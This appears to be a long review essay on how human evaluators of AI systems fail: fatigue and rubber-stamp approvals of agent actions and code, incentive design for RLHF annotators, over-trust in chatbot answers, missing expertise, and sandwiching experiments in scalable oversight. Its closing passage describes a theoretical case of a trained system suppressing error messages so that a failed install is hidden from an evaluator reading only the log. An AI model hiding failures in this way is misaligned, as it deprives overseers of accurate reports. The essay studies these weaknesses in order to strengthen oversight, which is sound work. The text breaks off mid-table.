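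A much longer project seems at first to show fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly in batches of 500. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

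But the later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. This may be because they sometimes worked side by side early on and influenced each other, but the study doesn't test this. The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and three tired people can agree on a wrong label.

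*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

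The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the remaining pull requests with little scrutiny.

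The study shows a steep fall in visible scrutiny, but it does not show that more errors were accepted. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, and AI-written changes did not attract an unusual number of quick fixes, though He and colleagues warn that both measures miss many defects. AI reviewers had also taken over much of the checking, going from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and may have caught what people no longer looked for. Some changes need no comment, so approving them without one isn't necessarily a mistake.

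Public code repositories show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests.

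### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that a break changes expert judgement comes from Israeli parole hearings, studied in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

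*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes two explanations from critics that don't involve tired judges. The judges may have ordered the cases by difficulty, so that prisoners heard late in a session differed from those heard early. A simulation also showed that the effect can look larger than it is if granting parole takes longer than refusing it. For example, a judge with ten minutes left before lunch might have time for a refusal but put off a case that looks likely to succeed. Refusals would then cluster at the end of the session even if the judge was alert.

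The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. Taken literally, it means that the merits of a case made almost no difference by the end of a session, and lawyers who appeared there regularly would almost certainly have noticed. Part of the drop comes from how the data were presented. Sessions varied in length, so the latest points are based on few cases, and National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that on most days the odds didn't quite reach zero.

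Research on other professions doesn't settle the matter. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports worse decisions by bank credit officers, who could not reorder their electronic queue of cases, and argues that neither objection applies to this finding. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* found no effect, and it criticises earlier work for explaining the direction of an effect only after seeing it. The parole judges supposedly drifted towards refusing, while users of coding agents drift towards approving. Either could count as taking the easy option, so a theory of fatigue needs to specify in advance which option is easy. Danziger and colleagues also had no gold labels, so even a real shift in rulings would not show that the judges made more mistakes.

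### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task or follows what the machine is doing, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. Coding agents add a stream of tedious approvals and more text than anyone can read. They conclude that the usual design of agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill on which oversight depends.

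The position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence supports some parts of its account better than others. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers matches the paper's prediction about attention within a session. The code reviewers' unexplained approvals also fit, although a doubled workload would produce them even if every reviewer were as skilled as before.

To show that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to test the same people without AI help before and after months of supervision, and compare them with people who had not supervised agents. None of the data above come from such a test. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) point partly the other way. Experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where to look,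 as Pang and colleagues' hurried readers did with practice. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt. They point out that agents take actions, while a search engine only returns results, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a fair worry about the future, but it isn't evidence that supervisors' skills have declined.

### Rest, rotation and smaller batches

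Breaks are the best-supported remedy for this decline. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated it, whereas urging people to be more attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. However, these results come from people watching dials. Even if a break restored Anthropic's testers to their early-session performance, the testers would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

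Feedback also helps, depending on its form. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, periodic reports on people's performance reduced the fall in their sensitivity during an 18-minute task from an effect size of 1.09 to 0.40. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision makes the low-prevalence shift larger, probably because it keeps reminding people that there is usually nothing to find.

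Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts, but they report no trial of either with people overseeing agents. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. This can reveal lapses but is less certain to prevent them. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, which is consistent with people becoming more willing to flag targets but no better at distinguishing them from non-targets.

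The evidence for smaller batches is only indirect. The code reviewers left comments in about three reviews a month, whether their load was normal or doubled. If that number reflects a fixed capacity, a lighter load would mean fewer silent approvals and a larger share of changes reviewed carefully, but not more careful reviews in total. Mitchell and colleagues propose grouping an agent's related actions into one review, which would reduce interruptions. But each review would be longer, and an evaluator with only a few minutes would again have to leave part of it unread.

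## Pay and incentives: how much effort evaluators put in

A rested evaluator with plenty of time can still decide to skim. Careful reading takes time they could spend on other paid work, and whether it earns them anything depends on how their employer pays. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a contractor who guessed earned as much as one who checked.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the employer) pays an agent (the evaluator) whose effort it cannot observe. The evaluator picks the level of effort $e$ that leaves the most after subtracting the cost of the effort from the expected pay:

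$$\max_e \; \mathbb{E}[\text{pay} \mid e] - c(e)$$

The employer sees finished verdicts and can afford to check only a sample of them. If pay doesn't depend on that sample, expected pay is the same for every effort level $e$, and the evaluator does best by putting in as little effort as the job allows.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers for $1 each. A careful check takes three minutes and gives the right verdict 95% of the time, while a skim takes one minute and gives the right verdict 70% of the time. If the evaluator values their time at $12 an hour, checking all 100 answers carefully costs them $60 worth of time, and skimming them costs $20.

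| Payment for 100 answers | Left over after careful work | Left over after skimming |
|---|---|---|
| $100 flat | $40 | $80 |
| $200 flat | $140 | $180 |
| $100, plus $60 if all 4 audited verdicts are right | $89 | $94 |
| $100, plus $60 if at least 17 of 20 audited verdicts are right | $99 | $86 |

Under flat pay, skimming leaves the evaluator $40 better off. Doubling the rate doesn't change that, because the skimmer gets the same raise. A $60 bonus makes careful work the better choice if the audit is large enough. With 20 audited verdicts, a careful evaluator earns the bonus 98% of the time and a skimmer 11% of the time. With only four, those rates are 81% and 24%, and the bonus no longer makes up for the extra work.

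The evaluator can also check some answers and skim the rest. Under the larger audit, their best plan is to check about seven answers in eight, which leaves them about $1.50 better off than checking everything. A pass mark gives people a reason to score slightly above it but no higher.

The audit also has to contain enough wrong answers. If nine in ten of the model's answers are right, an evaluator who approves every answer without reading it earns the bonus in 87% of batches while spending almost no time. If the employer instead audits ten right answers and ten wrong ones, the same evaluator gets only ten of the 20 verdicts right, which is always too few to earn the bonus.

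### When two careful people can disagree

The example assumes that the employer knows the right verdicts for the audited answers. In much of RLHF there are no right verdicts, because careful people comparing two replies may legitimately prefer different ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could still detect carelessness. In its model, an annotator reads each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin, and the company wants to estimate $\eta$.

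The usual way to check annotators' effort is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs of replies and count how often the two agree. On a pair that everyone would judge the same way, a careful annotator always agrees with the expert, and one who guesses at random agrees half the time. But if careful people, including the expert, would pick the first reply 70% of the time and the second 30%, a careful annotator agrees with the expert on only 58% of such pairs, against 50% for the random guesser. Telling those two rates apart takes a great many pairs.

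Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of four public datasets, an inspector would need to check between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the inspector knows exactly how the population would split on every pair. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company checks weekly, experts would have to inspect a few hundred of them each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to label the data instead.

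They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether the annotators choose the same reply again. This needs no expert, and it works even when people's tastes differ, because it compares each annotator only with themselves. If a careful annotator repeats 99% of their choices, one who reads only half the pairs will repeat about 75%.

Careless evaluators often go by cues, but this check assumes they choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer reply will repeat their choices perfectly, so the check would rate them as fully committed. It catches random carelessness but misses the systematic kind, which does more harm in training.

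### Golden questions

The company can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two conditions for these *golden questions* to work. The answer must be nearly certain, since otherwise a wrong response may reflect a difference in taste. The question must also look like all the others, or annotators will pay attention to it and skim the rest.

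They find suitable pairs by keeping those on which a reward model's prediction is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They suggest that human experts then filter the selected pairs.

They tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs and earned a bonus for getting two of them, the golden questions, right. Half of the participants saw golden questions that looked like the others. The rest saw the same two questions with an instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus". The other seven questions had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure how well each person did when no bonus depended on it.

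| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. With 45 people in each group and only two golden questions per person, the difference could easily be luck. The experiment shows that golden questions can help identify careful people. It had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show that the questions make anyone more careful.

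The pairs with the most certain answers are also likely to be the easiest, so an evaluator who skims may pass them all and still miss a subtle error in a long proof. And if a reward model chooses the questions, it may choose pairs on which it is confidently wrong in the same way as most people. A bonus would then reward evaluators for making the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep the expert filter.

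### How many are enough?

Annotators adjust their effort to the number of golden questions. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so annotators can let theirs drop closer to the pass mark without much risk of failing, as the evaluator in the worked example did by skimming one answer in eight. If their effort were fixed, a modest number of golden questions would be enough, because the company's chance of misjudging an annotator falls exponentially as it adds questions.

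Both papers work out what this costs the company. They compare it with an imaginary employer who can see effort directly and pay for exactly the amount it wants. A real employer does worse, because careful annotators sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that chance. With $n$ golden questions and a bonus for passing, the loss shrinks only in proportion to

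$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts this quantity by a bit more than half, and cutting it to a tenth would take over 1,100. The formula only describes how fast a loss shrinks when $n$ is large, so it doesn't give the probability of catching a careless annotator or the number of questions a company should use. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, up to a hundred, and warn that using too few leaves the system open to attack by annotators.

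The company does better to drop the pass mark and pay in proportion to the share of checked items that pass. The loss then shrinks like $1/n$, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions no payment scheme can make it shrink faster. The loss arises only because annotators dislike risk. If they didn't mind risk, a single check with a large enough payment depending on it would be sufficient in theory, though few people would accept a week's work on those terms.

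### Does better pay buy better work?

Evaluators in the worked example care only about money and time, but real evaluators may also take pride in their work or worry about losing their jobs. The most informative experiments come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks and can refuse to pay for work they find poor. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and offered 1,000 workers a base payment of 50 cents to proofread it.

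Workers who could earn a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also caught 1.3 more. Under the toy model, a flat raise should have no effect, but Ho and colleagues think workers never saw the pay as flat, because careless work might be rejected and a higher payment gave them more to lose. In support of this explanation, workers without a bonus caught 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake. The conditional bonus achieved the same gain as the unconditional one for less money, an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

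A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and large bonuses brought diminishing returns. This helps reconcile some earlier results that seem to conflict. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that changing the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort, but the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment, and there was no group without a bonus. The target for earning the bonus also mattered. Workers who had to find every mistake that others found did no better than workers offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

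Other studies found that pay increased only the quantity of work. Ho and colleagues report that when Mason and Watts paid workers more per task, the workers did more tasks but did not do them better. In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, performance pay also had a strong positive effect on quantity. Paying evaluators per verdict would probably increase the number of verdicts they give.

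Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses on three more tasks. Bonuses improved accuracy at spotting differences between pairs of images, and worked better than a flat payment of the same size. They made no clear difference to copying out handwriting, where workers already got 95% of the words right. They also made no difference to transcribing short recordings of people with strong accents, even though accuracy was only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve.

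The tasks differed in whether extra time helped. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In transcription, workers who took longer did no better, presumably because someone who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent won't make it out by trying harder. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results. It also matches the distinction between situational and domain weakness, since a bonus can increase effort, and effort helps only with situational weakness.

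### A month's income for a right answer

Perhaps those bonuses were too small. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested much larger ones with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions known to mislead people. Some were offered no bonus, some a chance to win about $1.30, and some a chance to win about $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income.

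Students thought no longer with the small bonus than with no bonus. The large bonus made them think about 40% longer, but compared with the small one, it significantly improved performance on only one of six tasks, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Sixty-eight researchers had predicted that performance would improve by an average of 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

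Performance improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but most people immediately think it costs 10. Solving the puzzle takes only some doubt about that first answer and simple arithmetic, so extra effort has a fair chance of helping. The other tasks required skills like combining probabilities correctly, and students who didn't know how to do that couldn't work it out by concentrating.

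### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

None of these participants had to judge an AI system's answers. Shaw and Nave (2026) came closer to testing this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave seven reflection puzzles to 1,372 participants across three experiments. Most puzzles appeared next to a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could choose whether to consult it, and they typed in their own final answer.

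Study 1, the baseline, tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

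Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest no time limit. Study 3, with 450 participants, offered some of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In both studies, everyone also solved one puzzle without the assistant.

| Condition | Solved without the assistant | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
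|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 20.2% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 25.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 27.7% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 20.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 42.3% |

The time limit made people much worse at solving puzzles on their own, but it did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice, which was already about three-quarters of the time without a limit. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies, they found that people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then solved the puzzle themselves in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without it. Some may have suspected the advice was wrong but had no time to find a better answer.

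Bonuses with feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. People also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Even so, they accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers. When the assistant was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% for people who worked without it under the same conditions.

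Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The name implies more about people's reasoning than the data can show. Someone who has found chatbots reliable at arithmetic may have sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be reasonable. They also found that participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less.

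Study 3 changed pay and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. The Nairobi results hint that much of the improvement came from feedback. In Nairobi, a small bonus without feedback didn't make students think longer, and a very large one helped only modestly on puzzles of the same type. People who are told that an obvious-looking answer was wrong learn that the puzzles contain traps and that the assistant can fall into them. But the Nairobi participants were different from those in Study 3, and only an experiment that varies pay and feedback separately could settle the question.

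A company can pay a bonus based on a sample of the work, but it can give immediate feedback only on items whose answers it already knows, which excludes ordinary RLHF items. It could give feedback on golden questions, which have known answers, but this would show annotators which questions were golden.

Participants also chose when to consult the assistant. Those who did may have been the ones who were stuck, and people who are stuck are poorly placed to reject an answer. Their task was to solve puzzles with the assistant's help, whereas evaluators are hired to find mistakes and may be more critical. On the other hand, half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

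### Handing the work to a language model

An evaluator can also paste the task into a chatbot instead of judging it, and get a plausible verdict with almost no effort. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. From workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made using them harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

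Both estimates come from small writing tasks in the early days of ChatGPT. Models are much better now, so workers are surely more tempted to use them. Picking one of two replies also leaves much less evidence of AI use than writing a summary does, and a worker can read the question aloud to a phone if the page blocks copying.

The checks described above are poorly suited to catching this. A good model will pass golden questions, since their answers are obvious by design, and it will often give the same verdict when the same pair comes up twice. A bonus for accuracy may even encourage workers to consult a chatbot. If a worker believes the chatbot judges better than they do, consulting it is the best way to earn the bonus. Participants in Study 3 followed correct advice a little more often when money and feedback were involved.

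To the company, the result may look like excellent work, and on easy items it may be. The harm comes when the model being evaluated and the model the worker consulted make the same errors, because the company is paying for a human to check for those errors and no human is doing so.

### Errors that pay can remove

Incentives reduce errors caused by lack of effort. An evaluator who could find mistakes by reading the whole answer, but doesn't because nobody pays for it, will find more if the employer audits enough verdicts and ties enough pay to them. Proofreading and comparing images are tasks of this kind, and much of the routine checking in RLHF presumably is too.

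Pay does little to reduce errors that evaluators make even when they try hard, as happened with the accented recordings and most of the Nairobi tasks. It also can't correct errors in the gold labels. A bonus rewards agreement with the label, so if the labels came from other hurried evaluators, it rewards people for guessing what those evaluators would have said. Wen and colleagues also paid a bonus for correct verdicts, which they could do because their tasks had known answers.

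Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap test for employers who don't know which kind of error their evaluators are making. The employer runs a small pilot at flat pay, using items with known answers, and checks whether the people who spend longer on the task do better. If they don't, a bonus will probably be wasted, and the employer needs evaluators who know more or a task that gives them more information.

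## Missing expertise and missing information

A chatbot suggests ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease, and two evaluators approve the answer. One is a layperson who doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The other is a pharmacist who knows this but sees only the chatbot's reply, not the message where the patient mentioned the disease. Better pay or more time wouldn't change either verdict, and showing both evaluators the patient's message would change only the pharmacist's verdict.

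Hiring experts would address the layperson's domain weakness, and a better screen would address the pharmacist's situational one. A company that sees only verdicts can't tell which weakness it is dealing with, so it may choose the wrong remedy.

### Outsiders with a search engine

GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, provides one of the best-known measurements of missing expertise. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them, as did specialists in other subjects, who could search the web.

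The outsiders chose the right option 34% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, while guessing would give 25%. Experts in the field scored 65%, according to a post for NYU by one of the benchmark's authors. In a quarter of the cases where these experts disagreed with the question's author, they later described their own mistake, and counting those answers as correct raises their score to 74%. Some of the remaining disagreements presumably come from faulty questions.

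The outsiders were careful and unhurried. They spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, and large bonuses gave them a reason to get it right. A question about quantum computing suggests what they were missing. An expert pointed out that the right answer must satisfy certain general conditions, so testing the options against them is enough to find it, without a long calculation. Anyone can look up those conditions, but an outsider doesn't know to look for them.

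Some outsiders would no doubt have got further in a day than in 35 minutes. But learning enough quantum mechanics to see the shortcut takes a course of study, so this counts as a domain weakness.

The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because GPQA uses questions intended to be "Google-proof". GPQA also tests people on solving problems rather than checking solutions. An outsider with a worked solution to check might score above 34%, or below it if the solution was wrong but persuasive.

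Artificial Analysis reports that by late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The experts' 65% can't be compared with that score, because the subset includes only questions that both experts got right, or that one got right while the other made a clear mistake. But someone from outside the field who had to judge the model's answers would do far worse on these questions than the model.

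### Judging real answers

Studies of people who judge chatbot answers are closer to an evaluator's job. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) gave 12 programmers questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, each with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person. The programmers could run the code and read documentation, and all of them tested at least part of an answer. They could usually tell which answer was ChatGPT's, but they still overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers.

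When the researchers asked why they had overlooked errors, seven programmers cited ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations, and six cited their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and overlooking errors, but with 12 people and 56 pairs of ratings, their test could have detected only a large effect. Programmers often missed errors when checking an answer meant running it in a full programming environment or going through long documentation, so they may have missed some because of the effort required rather than a lack of knowledge.

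In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), laypeople judged whether answers to medical questions were valid, without knowing who had written them. The answers were only about 40 words long, so time and effort mattered less. The laypeople accepted 81% of the doctors' answers and 95% of the GPT-3 answers that physicians had rated as highly accurate. For GPT-3 answers that physicians had rated as less accurate, the acceptance rate was only eight points lower, at 87%.

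Some of the answers behind the 87% figure may not have been wrong, so it is not simply a false acceptance rate. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the four physicians said "maybe" or worse, so some may have been only doubtful. The physicians also knew that an AI system had written the answers, which may have made some of the gold labels too harsh. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know it rated the two about the same.

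Laypeople did much better in a newer survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). Its 115 participants read 15 short chatbot conversations about common complaints such as heartburn, rashes and a child's fever. An average of 23% accepted inaccurate advice as accurate, with a range of 11% to 36% across the pieces of advice, while 75% accepted the accurate advice. The researchers labelled the advice themselves, and no clinician checked it.

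Several differences could explain why the figure was 87% in one study and 23% in the other. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI system write wrong advice on request, which probably made the errors more obvious than those GPT-3 made without being asked to. Many people also know something about heartburn, but few know what to do about a nerve disorder after a brain injury, a topic in the earlier study. Participants in the newer survey could also give a neutral answer, and about a fifth did when the advice was wrong.

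Denecke and Gabarron found no link between people's health literacy and their overall trust in the chatbot's advice. This evidence is limited because people rated their own literacy on a single question. The analysis also didn't test whether people with higher health literacy were better at telling good advice from bad.

Evaluators with different levels of expertise can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medication.

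| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in chatbot answers | Found factual errors in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on preferences, but the expert found errors in three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did. A company that collected only preferences would miss this difference and might conclude that the beginner can replace the expert. Nobody can tell who was right without gold labels for the individual facts, and the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did. Still, the evaluators agreed too little about factual errors for their error reports to be interchangeable.

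Experts and laypeople can also prefer different answers. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. A reward model trained on the laypeople's choices would push a chatbot away from what the professionals recommend.

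People who can't judge an answer's content rely on other cues, as hurried evaluators do. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators tended to treat dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

### One step outside the field

Few evaluators are experts in everything a single answer covers. A programmer reviewing code may know the language but not the library the code uses. Even experts in the same subfield can know different things, according to the GPQA author's post for NYU.

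This does less harm if people notice when they have left their own field. Google relies on this when it tells its raters to skip prompts outside their expertise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that raters will notice. The researchers paid contractors to review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors came from the pool that had helped to train the model and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code, consult manuals or decline a task.

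The option to decline tasks did little to keep contractors within their competence. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because a task was broken or not in English. When the researchers read the reviews, they found that contractors sometimes clearly lacked the knowledge they needed, for example of a particular library. The contractors may not have noticed the gap, or they may have carried on because an imperfect review seemed better than none.

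Asking people how confident they are may not help much either. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of comments, and were about as confident when a comment contained a fallacy as when it didn't. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written a medical answer. They were right about half the time, and rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

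Neither experiment tested specialists outside their field, and a specialist may have a better sense of their limits than a random participant. A direct test would have specialists judge answers in their own field and in a neighbouring one, and record their confidence each time. If their confidence fell along with their accuracy in the neighbouring field, a company could pass the cases they were unsure about to someone else, but if only their accuracy fell, the company couldn't use their confidence to tell which verdicts to check.

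### A model between two groups of people

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned Cotra's proposal of sandwiching into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Sandwiching places a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems in a way that keeps working when they outperform their supervisors.

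A full sandwiching study runs in two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model, without help from experts, until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. Experts then check whether the non-experts were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and try again. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise models that know more than they do, and the experts catch mistakes that nobody could catch in that future. The researchers aim for a method that works on the first attempt and so no longer needs the experts.

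Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and the researchers used known answers in place of experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school, university and professional subjects. Another had five minutes to answer QuALITY questions about long stories. Participants mainly lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions, while for the story questions they lacked information because they had no time to finish the text that contained the answer.

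| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or unhurried readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone, and the model helped more on story questions than on exam questions. People answering exam questions were slightly underconfident without the model, but with its help they became overconfident, averaging 80% confidence while being right 75% of the time. People who had its help on story questions averaged 75% confidence and were right 77% of the time.

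The participants' notes suggest a reason. Readers could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. People with an exam question had no text to check against, so they compared the model's answers with one another, for instance by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. When the combined vote gave an exam answer the maximum confidence of 99%, that answer was wrong 19% of the time.

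These numbers come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone, because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, feedback that supervisors of a more capable model wouldn't have. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that later researchers used sandwiching to study whether large models can learn from the imperfect labels of smaller ones.

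### When the evaluator sees only the log

Knowing more pharmacology wouldn't help the pharmacist who never saw the patient's message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when evaluators lack information rather than expertise. It distinguishes the *state*, which is what really happened, from the *observation*, which is the part of it the evaluator sees. Different states can produce the same observation.

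Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of states $s$, such as everything an AI system did on a user's computer. An evaluator who sees only the observation $o$ considers which sequences could have produced it, gives each a probability $B$, and takes the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

RLHF then trains the system to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. A reward model may have even less information than a person. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's input did not include the story that the questions were about.

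In the paper's main example, the system installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. The evaluator reads only the log. The system can add an option to its command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed attempt does not appear in the log. In one set of values the paper uses, the driver alone is worth 1 and both programs together are worth 11. A failed attempt lowers the total to −4, or to −5 if the system hid the failure.

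After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message that the driver works, just as it would if the system had stopped after the driver. An evaluator who assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure therefore values this log at $(1-h) \times 1 + h \times (-5)$, or $1 - 6h$. When attempts succeed half the time, the system's three options compare as follows.

| What the system does after installing the driver | True average value | Apparent value if $h$ = 20% | Apparent value if $h$ = 90% |
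|---|---|---|---|
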